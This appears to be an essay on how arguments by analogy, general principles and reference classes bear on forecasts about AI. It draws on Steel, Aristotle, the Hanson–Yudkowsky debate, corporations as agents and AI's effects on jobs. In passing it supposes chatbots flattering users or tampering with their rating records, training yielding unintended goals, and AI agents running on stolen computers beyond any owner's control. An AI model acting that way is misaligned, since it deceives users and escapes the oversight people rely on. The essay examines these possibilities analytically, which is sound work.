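The philosopher Daniel Steel examined a version of this problem in a 2008 book about scientists who study animals to learn about people. To apply their results to people, the scientists need to know that a substance works the same way in the human body. But if they knew how it worked in the human body, they might not need the animal studies. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle.

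In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses Steel's main case, aflatoxins, a group of poisons made by mold. They cause liver cancer in rats, but adult mice are much more resistant. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more liver cancer, but many of them have hepatitis B, which causes it too, and nobody can ethically run the experiment on people. So scientists had to work out whether people are more like rats or more like mice in this respect. Counting similarities would not have helped, because rats and mice are much more like each other than either is like people.

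Steel answers that scientists don't need to know the whole process in people. They can compare the stages where the species are most likely to differ, or a later stage that any important difference would affect. Suppose the process in rats leads through stages A, B, C and D to cancer, and the species are most likely to differ at B. If everything that leads to cancer has to pass through D, any important difference at B should show up at D. If scientists find that D is similar in people, they don't need to examine B and C.

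With aflatoxins, the species were most likely to differ in metabolism. The first phase is similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans don't. Researchers also found the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse, without having to trace the whole path to a tumor in a person.

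But people had already eaten aflatoxins, and some already had cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method is much harder to use when the cause is not yet present in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people may use them for fishing instead. Until someone hands out nets in the new region, there are no statistics on how people there use them. Handing them out would show whether they work there, but then nobody would need the results from the first region. Khosrowi suggests looking for other evidence, such as whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes and what people say they would do with a net.

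The same difficulty applies to predictions about AI systems that nobody has built. Researchers can study parts of the process in existing models, much as toxicologists study human cells in a dish. For instance, they can check whether training ever produces goals that differ from the training objective. But they still have to argue from today's models to later ones, so the reasoning remains circular, though less so.

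Reiss (2017), in *Against External Validity*, objects that Steel's method still takes more knowledge of mechanisms than scientists usually have, especially in the social sciences. He also thinks researchers should begin with a hypothesis about the target, not with the source, and look for whatever evidence bears on it, including evidence from a source. For example, laboratory rats and mice exposed to the chemical vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical, and because it is so rare, other causes could hardly explain the link. The animal experiments made the hypothesis about humans more specific, and the human cases then provided strong evidence for it.

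An analogy for AI can be useful in the same way if it implies something specific that researchers can look for. A comparison that implies only that AI will be "disruptive" doesn't help, because almost anything could count as confirming it.

### Questions to put to an AI analogy

Anyone who hears AI compared to something else can ask:

1. What is the projected feature, and is the claim that AI will have it, that AI could have it, or that someone should check?
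2. What produced the feature in the source, and how do we know?
3. What conditions did that process rely on?
4. What corresponds to each condition in the AI system, and do we know whether the system has it?
5. Where are the two processes likeliest to differ, and has anyone looked there?
6. If the comparison is right, what should we see in AI systems that we wouldn't otherwise expect?

Some salespeople on commission push products that their customers don't need, so perhaps a chatbot trained on users' ratings will tell users what they want to hear. The salespeople's pay depends on sales, misleading a customer can increase sales, and salespeople repeat what has worked. The chatbot has a counterpart for each of these: its training depends on ratings, flattery can raise ratings, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common.

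Salespeople want money and a chatbot isn't paid, but this difference doesn't weaken the analogy. Wanting money matters in this argument only because it leads salespeople to repeat what worked, and gradient descent leads a chatbot to do the same, whether or not the chatbot wants anything. Researchers therefore have good reason to test chatbots for flattery.

Suppose someone uses the same comparison to argue that a chatbot will tamper with the record of its ratings, as a dishonest salesperson might falsify sales figures. A salesperson who does this for the first time wants the money and has thought of a new way to get it, rather than repeating something that worked before. This time the difference in motive could be critical, and researchers have to study the chatbot to find out whether it has anything that works like that motive.

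## The view that a general principle, not the comparison, should do the work

The comparison with salespeople on commission gave us a reason to test chatbots for flattery because one general claim covers both cases. Anything that repeats whatever earned it a reward will flatter if flattery earns a reward. Anyone who accepts that claim can apply it to chatbots without mentioning salespeople. Some people think every good analogy about AI works this way. In their view, a comparison is useful because it leads to a principle, or to an abstraction such as "agent" or "optimization process", and people should then argue from the principle and check it.

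### Aristotle's argument from example

Davies (1985), in *Analogy*, traces the modern concept of analogy partly to Aristotle's *paradeigma*, or argument from example. Aristotle's illustration was whether Athens should fight its neighbor Thebes. Thebes's war against its own neighbor, Phocis, had been bad for Thebes. So fighting neighbors is bad, and fighting Thebes would be bad for Athens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this argument into an induction from a single case to the general claim about attacking neighbors, and a deduction from that claim to Athens. The deduction is certain, so only the induction is risky. The general claim is false as it stands, because many states have gained by attacking a neighbor.

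If the claim were true, however, we wouldn't need the war with Phocis. "Fighting neighbors is bad" and "Thebes is a neighbor of Athens" already imply that it would be bad for Athens to fight Thebes, even if the war with Phocis turned out to be a legend. The example may have helped somebody think of the principle, but it is no longer a premise in the argument.

A single case can sometimes support a general claim. One careful measurement of the melting point of pure gold is enough to predict the next, because we already know that samples of an element behave alike in this respect. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and W. V. Quine both allowed for such cases, Cartwright for well-controlled experiments on materials with stable natures and Quine for natural kinds. A single war can't support a general claim in this way, and neither can a single example of most things people compare with AI.

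Aristotle also described an argument from likeness, which goes straight from one case to another. He recommended it to debaters because opponents accept it more readily and are less likely to notice the general claim behind it. Listeners therefore have good reason to ask what the general claim is.

When Aristotle defended his comparisons, he usually stated a general principle. For example, he compared the salt in the sea to the salt in sweat, and explained both by saying that everything that grows leaves an earthy residue, much as burning does. He was wrong, since most of the sea's salt comes from rocks worn away by water. But because he stated the principle, a critic could test it on plants and animals without knowing anything about the sea.

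### Determination rules

A weaker kind of principle makes the argument valid but still requires the example. In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, who were studying how computers could reason by analogy, proposed determination rules. Under such a rule, certain factors determine the value of another feature, but the rule doesn't specify that value.

The encyclopedia adapts an example from them in which a used car's value to a particular buyer depends on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Suppose your neighbor's car matches yours on all six and is worth $9,000 to this buyer. That rule and the comparison together prove that your car is also worth $9,000 to the same buyer. You couldn't work out the value from the rule alone, and without the rule, the neighbor's car would only suggest what yours is worth.

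In symbols, the rule is *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ), where *Q* is the price and the *P*s are the factors. We don't have to know *F*, only that it exists. The list can include a factor that doesn't affect the price, such as color for a buyer who doesn't care about it. In the simplest case, either everything with property *P* has feature *Q* or nothing with *P* does, and one example is enough to find out which.

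Some arguments about AI rest on a general principle. For example, two copies of a language model respond alike to the same input if they have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), software and settings. An engineer who finds a flaw in one copy can therefore conclude that the other has it too.

But the method fails as soon as the cases differ on a listed factor. If your car has another 10,000 miles on it, the rule gives no price, and you need to know how mileage affects value. The list also has to be complete, and in research it rarely is. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. He had no list of everything that determines whether a drug relieves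 pain. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch effects that no theory predicted, so they can't wait for a complete list.

To apply a determination rule to the comparison between human evolution and AI training, someone would have to show that a few properties of a training process determine whether it produces unintended goals, and that evolution and gradient descent match on all of those properties. That is at least as hard as defending the original analogy. The rule does clarify what a proof would require, but nobody in the AI debate has such a proof.

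### Hanson and Yudkowsky on which abstractions to trust

Most people who argue from a principle about AI rely on something looser than a determination rule. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about which abstractions to use. Their main question was whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon far surpass everyone and everything else. They later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

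Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, argued that resembling something that works does not by itself make a thing work. A computer chip resembles an abacus, but it adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out. It would work just as well if no abacus had ever existed. He was mainly criticizing people who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because brains are also networks of neurons. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and compared the approach to voodoo.

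A later commenter was right that this passage "has aged poorly", since all the leading chatbots are neural networks. Yudkowsky had also written that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to brains, how the design would produce intelligence. But developers succeeded largely by training bigger networks on more data and measuring the results. He was right that the resemblance to brains proved nothing, but the weakness of that argument was not a reason to expect neural networks to fail.

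Hanson objected in the comments that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a causal one to someone who knows the right abstractions. That November, he developed the point in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), using a hammer as an example. How hard a hammer hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in recoil, while the danger of holding it up in a thunderstorm depends on its length and whether it conducts electricity. A hammer may also resemble a mask in texture and color, which is useless for estimating the effort of carrying it around but relevant to choosing something to hang on a wall. So he thought it was a mistake to call a feature deep or superficial without saying what we want to know.

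Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that we also have to ask where an abstraction came from. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little volume and would be very awkward to carry. We see this by imagining the pin going into the kit, so we need a causal picture to know which features to include. Hanson had also used the word "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and future self-improving AI. Yudkowsky wrote that to group them under one word was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

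Hanson answered that his abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky preferred an abstraction of his own, the optimization process, meaning anything that can find the rare good outcomes among an enormous number of possibilities. Randomly jumbling the parts of a car will almost never produce something that drives. Human designers can find the arrangements that do, and natural selection can find bodies that work, so both are optimization processes.

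Yudkowsky argued that until now the optimizers themselves had hardly changed. Natural selection produced brains, but genes rarely altered how selection works, and people invented science without redesigning their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would get better at improving itself, so past growth would be a poor guide to how fast it would progress.

This argument relies on an abstraction, with no close precedent, and it leaves an important number open. Knowing that a process is a feedback loop doesn't tell us whether it will grow or die out. In Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron might lead to 0.9994 new neutrons or to 1.0006. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds there would be two or three in the first case and about 400,000 in the second.

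Hanson cited a case in which the loop seems to have been too weak. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting" because Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains.

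### Testing near and applying far

In "Test Near, Apply Far", one of the essays in the debate, Hanson advised testing an abstraction on things we know well before relying on it for things we don't. If a physicist proposes a new kind of matter to explain the voids between galaxies, for example, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby. New abstractions are easy to invent, and we know too few facts about a distant case to expose a bad one.

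Hanson had already tried this with Yudkowsky's account of optimization. As he read it, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with new optimizers, and the next biggest with changes to how an optimizer works, such as sex in biology or writing and science among humans. But the beginnings of humanity, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although only the first brought a new optimizer. Hanson also did not believe that writing caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did little to help farmers. He could have made this point more strongly, because farming in the Near East began thousands of years before writing.

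Yudkowsky could reject this test, since he had said that growth over time was the wrong thing to plot. He wanted to compare the optimization that goes into a process with its products. But nobody can check his version against history either until someone can measure how much optimization went into farming.

He also raised a good objection to Hanson's advice when he asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, could have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. Hanson's rule protects us from bad abstractions, but it may leave us with none to use when something really new arrives.

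Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason from familiar parts in a new arrangement, and aircraft show how that can work. One reader of his follow-up essay, *Failure By Analogy*, defended analogies as a source of guesses, arguing that because birds flap their wings, flapping is worth trying in a flying machine. But inventors needed lift, which doesn't require flapping. In 1901 the Wright brothers measured the lift on small model wings in a wind tunnel, and two years later they applied the same principle to fly the first powered airplane. For self-improving AI, the closest equivalent to those tests would be to measure how much a given improvement in a system speeds up the next one.

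In his later essay *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson said his main criticism of discussions about AI risk was that they used untested abstractions. He suggested vetting an abstraction by looking for examples it should fit, and by checking whether related abstractions give the same answer about the same case. He also trusted academics to be choosier about abstractions than people outside universities. One reader objected that respected physicians had been wrong for centuries, until they began to check their ideas against experiments. The objection applies to Hanson's own appeal to thousands of researchers. Economists have tested their ideas about growth on economies run by people, and those tests are good evidence about AI only if the results don't depend on people being in charge.

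### Corporations as agents made of parts

People often compare AI with corporations by calling both agents, meaning things that pursue goals and adjust their actions to reach them. One principle they take from corporations is that an agent made of parts can pursue a goal that none of its parts has.

Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, but each has a different doubt.

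| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | no | yes | yes | no |
| Second director | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third director | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the directors vote on the launch itself, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on the three questions separately, each one passes by two to one, and the company launches a product that every director opposes. Philosophers call this kind of problem a discursive dilemma.

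Before applying the principle to AI, we have to decide what the parts are. The parts of a single neural network are numbers, which don't want anything, so no part wants what the network pursues, whether the network is perfectly obedient or dangerous. If the parts are the developers, the principle means that a company can release an AI system that none of its staff wanted, which is a claim about companies rather than about AI. The principle is most useful when the parts are several AI agents working as a team. The team might do something that each agent would have rejected, so it isn't enough to test the agents one at a time.

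Corporations also come up in arguments about whether people can control AI, and there the word "agent" leaves out a good deal:

| Property of corporations | Part of being an agent? | Possible effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| pursue goals | yes | they may look for ways around a rule |
| respond to circumstances | yes | penalties can change what they do |
| have human members | no | employees can refuse, resign or talk to the press |
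| decide slowly | no | outsiders have time to react |
| have legal limits | no | courts can fine them or break them up |

An optimist can argue that corporations are agents more powerful than any one person, that their goals often differ from the public's, and that governments have mostly kept them under control, so governments can probably control powerful AI agents too. A pessimist can answer that corporations do serious harm even though human members, slow decisions and legal limits restrain them. An AI agent might have none of these restraints, so it would be much harder to control. Both are describing the same corporations, but the optimist treats these restraints as details, while the pessimist thinks they are the reason control has worked.

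Whether people argue from a general principle or from a comparison, they have to say which AI system they mean. If a company runs a chatbot on its own computers, its employees can shut the chatbot down and people can sue the company, but an AI agent running on stolen computers would have no such employees or owner.

We can't tell which of them is right from the word "agent", but comparing corporations that differ in these properties gives some evidence. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. This suggests that slow decisions do matter, since a person placing orders by telephone could not have lost the money so fast. At the East India Company, however, slowness weakened control. Letters took months to travel between London and India, so the directors could learn of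 a war after their own officials had begun it. Two cases can't show how large the effect is, but they suggest that an agent's speed relative to whoever is supposed to stop it is a better abstraction than "slow".

### Predicting something new about known cases

If an abstraction only redescribes what we already know about corporations, we have little reason to trust it about AI. "Corporations are agents that pursue goals" fits almost anything a corporation does, because we can always name a suitable goal afterward. We have more reason to trust an abstraction if it predicts something about corporations that we had not yet noticed and that could turn out to be false.

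In the voting example, suppose each director has a 70% chance of answering yes to each of the three questions, independently of the other answers. A board of three approves all three questions 48% of the time. But a single director answers yes to all three 34% of the time, so a vote on the launch itself passes less often. With nine directors the difference is much larger.

| Size of board | Launches if it votes on each question | Launches if it votes on the launch |
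|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 27% |
| 9 | 73% | 16% |

The model predicts that adding directors would make one kind of board bolder and the other more cautious, which isn't obvious. Researchers could test this on real boards, or on panels of judges, who also have to choose between voting on each issue and voting on the outcome. If the pattern didn't appear, some assumption in the model would be wrong, perhaps the one about independence.

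The calculation doesn't require the voters to be human, to decide slowly or to obey the law, so it also applies to a team of AI agents that vote in this way. Their votes are less likely to be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same judgments. If nine copies always agreed, both methods would approve 34% of launches and the dilemma would never arise. Someone building such a team can measure how often the copies disagree.

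## The view that many past cases are better than one close comparison

When a question can't be tested in advance, such as how AI will affect employment over the next thirty years, many forecasters look at how similar cases turned out. They collect a reference class, meaning a set of past cases of the same general kind, and find the base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome.

### The outside view

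In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recruited a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the draft would take to finish, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

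Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's original method the inside view, because the members reasoned from their own plan and progress. Someone taking the outside view starts from the base rate and adjusts it only modestly for the details. The inside view fails partly because plans leave out setbacks that are each unlikely, such as the textbook team's divorces and illnesses. If twenty setbacks each have an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%.

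*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A person who forecasts from one vivid analogy does much the same. To take the outside view of Hinton's tiger cub, we would have to ask how often things that were appealing when young became dangerous later, counting harmless cases such as kittens as well.

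Kahneman admits that the accuracy of the forecast for his own team was a fluke. He claims only that the outside view gives roughly the right range "if the reference class is properly chosen".

Forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of people give probabilities for events such as elections and missile launches, provide better evidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Finding a comparison class was the first of ten items in the training, so we can't tell how much it contributed. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied forecasters' written explanations, using a program trained on 200 of them to recognize comparison classes, partly from words such as "last", "year" and "average". The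 best forecasters used comparison classes more, but they also did more to weigh opposing considerations, so the classes may be only part of the reason they did well. Most of the questions also resolved within about a year, and many concerned events with a long record, but neither is usually true of forecasts about advanced AI.

### Experiments with structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a more careful way of choosing past cases. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. The experts listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers.

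Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. But nobody assigned experts to that last group, so its members may simply have known more about such conflicts. Direct experience with the closest case is also what someone who prefers a single deep comparison would recommend.

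Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tried a simpler version with business students. The students read a disguised description of a real space mission and chose one of five ranges for the share of its objectives it would achieve. About 23% were right unaided and 27% with analogies. Those percentages seem to correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the percentage rose only because there were fewer wrong answers. When small groups pooled their analogies, 57% of the groups were right, apparently four out of seven. But by then the students had already seen the question, and they had internet access and two hours to discuss it. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help.

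People can also forecast conflicts without using past cases. Green (2005) had people role-play the parties to eight conflicts, and the combined forecasts from these role-plays were right for seven of the eight. The combined forecasts aren't directly comparable with the 60% figure for single experts. Still, imitating how a conflict works seems to be a serious alternative to collecting similar conflicts.

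The structured procedure also leaves people free to choose and describe the cases. Green and Armstrong used it to forecast the outcome of what they called the global warming "alarm", with 26 earlier alarms as analogies. Gelman (2013) checked two of them in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*. He is a statistician who had worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast that radon causes lung cancer as wrong in direction, as though radon saved lives. One of Gelman's readers noticed that they had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate.

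If a class contains only false alarms, its base rate of true alarms is zero, whatever is happening to the climate. Someone could build a similar class for AI by collecting warnings about technology that turned out to be wrong. An opponent could instead collect warnings that people should have listened to, such as those about asbestos.

### The reference class problem

Even an honest forecaster has to decide which class a case belongs to. Suppose a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. His chance of living to 80 might be 60% if we go by men of his age, 40% if we go by smokers, and 75% if we go by marathon runners. We could narrow the class to smokers who run marathons, but he also has a job, a diet and a family history, and if we include everything about him, he is the only member of the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

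The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every informative theory of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, not only the theory that defines probability as a frequency. If probability is the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome, we have to decide which features belong to the setup. If it is a degree of belief, and beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, we don't need a reference class, but then a person can give mass unemployment any probability without making a mistake. If we add the rule that beliefs should follow observed frequencies, we have to say which frequencies they should follow.

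Hájek concluded that a probability is always relative to some condition. A man who smokes and runs has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and these don't contradict each other. Hájek conceded that we still have to work out which one to act on.

The problem of choosing a reference class is more manageable when someone makes a great many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can then keep it small, although they can't solve it for an individual case. The problem is also easier for railway planners, because railways are a lot alike. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, built a database of them that, according to *The outside view*, planners have used to adjust cost estimates for London's Crossrail. It is harder with AI because people disagree about which past cases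 belong in the same class.

### Three classes for AI and jobs

At least three reference classes seem reasonable for the effect of AI on employment, and they point in different directions:

| Reference class | Examples | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| earlier automation | power looms, tractors, cash machines | particular jobs disappeared, and other work replaced them |
| general-purpose technologies | steam, electricity, computers | large changes, spread over decades |
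| arrivals of more capable competitors | engines replacing horses, better-armed peoples invading | the less capable side lost most of its position |

The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, as workers moved into other jobs. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1910 to only about 3 million in 1960, and new uses for them did not make up for the work they lost.

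Even when we agree on the class, the base rate depends on how we divide history into cases. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, a traditional rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability that it happens next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we count steam, electricity and computers as three cases with no permanent mass unemployment, the rule gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of causing it. If we count twenty separate machines instead, it gives 1 in 22. Harrod had the same difficulty deciding what counts as one ball in his urn.

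We also have to decide whose outcome to record. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing, and argues that societies have eventually absorbed every such shock. One of his examples is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages, which he describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". The Aztec and Inca states did not survive, so for them the same event belongs in the third class.

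### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the strongest case for the first two classes. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and contrasts this with treating it as a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they did not claim AI was unimportant.

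Their argument is better than a base rate alone because it includes a reason for the past to repeat. *Lab vs. Life* describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. Suppose a model learns to read X-rays. Someone still has to turn it into a product that works with a hospital's records, the hospital has to buy it, and then doctors, insurers and regulators have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

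The later stages can take decades, especially where errors are dangerous. Electricity was slow too. Around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first American power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. Owners gained most from electricity after they had rearranged their factories around it. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. So models can improve quickly on tests while work changes slowly.

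Critics reply that AI may be able to take over the new tasks as well. Displaced workers found other work in the past because machines made goods cheaper, which raised demand, and because new tasks appeared that only people could do. A cash machine can't arrange a mortgage, so tellers spent more time on customers. New tasks no longer protect workers if AI can learn them before people can retrain.

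Horses show how a good base rate can stop working. Railways took over much of the long-distance hauling, but they also brought more freight to towns, and horses carried it from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1910. A forecaster who relied on those seventy years of mechanization would have expected the number to keep rising. Then trucks and tractors took over local hauling and plowing, and the number fell.

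Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people, unlike horses, decide which jobs to hand over. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. That is possible, but it depends on whether supervision remains worth paying for as the systems improve, and we can't learn that from railways and electric motors.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market in 2035, but objects to concluding that AI belongs with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. The objection seems correct, since the first tractors also spread gradually.

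### Whether AI is different

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for things like textbook projects. But he objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it, so he didn't trust past growth as a guide to self-improving AI. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which human engineers thinking at human speed had kept going. He admitted that he might be able to infer from causal reasoning that progress should speed up if AI took over the engineering, but not by how much.

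The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people used "outside view" for too many methods, including using base rates, extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounded strange. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records his proposal to replace the term with less ambiguous ones. Kahneman's argument supports using base rates, but it gives no reason to reject a claim because it sounds like science fiction. If someone says that on the outside view AI will be fine, we should ask which cases they counted.

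Skeptics object to the reply that AI is different because, for any base rate, someone can imagine a system so capable that the base rate no longer applies. If factories took decades to adopt electricity, they can say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the delays, and if current AI also spreads slowly, they can say that the claim was about a later system. No observation can then count against the claim, so people who start with probabilities of 1% and 50% may never come closer to agreeing.

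This is a good objection to an argument that relies on intelligence in general, but it is weaker against one that names a particular difference. Electricity could drive a factory's machines but could not learn to keep its accounts, so the history of electricity is weak evidence about what happens when one technology can do both. We can also measure how quickly AI learns a new job.

The claim that AI is "normal" can be just as hard to refute, because if electricity was normal, an enormous economic upheaval over forty years would be normal too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological" to the people who hold them. They also thought it strange that many readers had moved toward their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. A forecast about decades should not depend much on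 one release, good or bad.

Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025 he, Narayanan, Kapoor and several others published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, but thought such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. So they disagree largely about whether and when AI will leave the class of normal technologies, where both sides now put it.

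### Comparing the errors, and a record that could decide

A single close analogy may be unrepresentative, but a large set of past cases may mix ones that work differently. Suppose a historian collects twenty technologies (the numbers here are invented). Sixteen took over one kind of task, and the affected workers did badly in the long run in only one case. The other four took over nearly everything some group of workers did, and those workers did badly in three cases.

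The base rate of bad outcomes is 4 in 20, or 20%, for the whole class, but about 6% for the sixteen and 75% for the four. So 20% is much too high if AI is like the sixteen and much too low if it is like the four. It is the right estimate for someone who gives AI a 20% chance of being like the four. The four do make up 20% of the class, but that share depends on which cases the historian collected and is not evidence about AI. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% should put the probability of a bad outcome at about 41%.

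Using only the four closest cases doesn't solve the problem, because four cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the true rate of bad outcomes among such technologies were 50%, three or more of the four would still turn out badly 31% of the time. With one case, the historian's estimate could only be 0% or 100%. So a close analogy is more informative than a broad class only when we have good evidence that AI shares its mechanism, and even then we need some idea of how reliably that mechanism produces the outcome.

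Forecasters could test the two approaches by writing down probabilities in advance for the same questions, chosen so that the approaches disagree. Suppose a forecaster who relies on earlier technologies gives each of ten events a 20% chance, and one who relies on AI's ability to learn new tasks gives each a 60% chance. If six of the events happen, the results favor the second forecaster by about 46 to 1. If two happen, they favor the first by about 28 to 1. If four happen, they hardly favor either. These ratios assume that the events are independent. Events in AI often aren't, because one technical advance can bring about several of them, so ten questions spread over different industries would be a better test than ten about programmers.

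Researchers could also test both approaches on past cases, giving forecasters only what people knew at the time. Horses in 1910 would be one case, but the researchers would need a rule for choosing the others to avoid repeating the mistake with the 26 alarms.

The most useful forecasts about AI and jobs would be about how long it takes AI to take over the new tasks that companies hire people to do after automating old ones. If AI is like earlier automation, most of those new jobs should last for decades. If it is more like the engines that replaced horses, each new set of jobs should last less time than the one before, and that could become visible well before total employment falls.

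## The view that analogies should not serve as arguments about AI

People who compare AI with dozens of past technologies still disagree about which ones to count. Some critics think making such comparisons is itself a mistake, and that people should base their arguments about AI on what AI systems are like and how developers build them. Matthew Barnett, who researches the future of AI, made this case in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024).

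### Why a chimpanzee?

Barnett collected ten analogies from people discussing the dangers of AI, including comparisons to an alien species, octopuses, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. He thinks such comparisons establish "almost nothing of importance" about how real AI systems work. Yet audiences take them as models of AI, and speakers often intend this, even when nobody has a credible model to offer.

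Barnett looked more closely at another analogy, which Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, relayed in a podcast interview. She said that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute and charming, but however well you raise it, it "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid". He guessed that a retriever would have undermined her thesis.

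He accepts the chimpanzee analogy as a way to show that misalignment is possible, since a friendly young chimpanzee can become a dangerous adult. He objects when someone uses it to suggest that misalignment is likely, because a frightening image is no better as evidence than a pleasant one. He makes the same objection to comparisons with human evolution, and asks why people don't compare AI with learning within a person's lifetime instead.

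People also take details from a vivid analogy without any argument that those details apply to AI. Someone who calls AI alien may mean only that its behavior is hard to predict, but Barnett said the word makes him think of beings that share no history or concepts with us, and of a Hollywood species bent on extermination. Whether AI will be like that is an open question, but listeners may assume it will be without noticing.

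A comparison can mislead even when it is accurate. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed the description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings together words it has seen without regard to their meaning. Barak granted that this fits the training, in which a model learns to predict text. But the description also suggests that a model slightly better at prediction will be only slightly more capable. The version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion adjustable values guessed the next piece of text correctly with a probability of roughly 14%, and the version with 175 billion did so with a probability of 17.7%. Yet the smaller version was right 9.2% of the time on three-digit subtraction, and the larger one 94.2%. Barak concluded that we can probably say, at most, that one aspect of AI is like something else.

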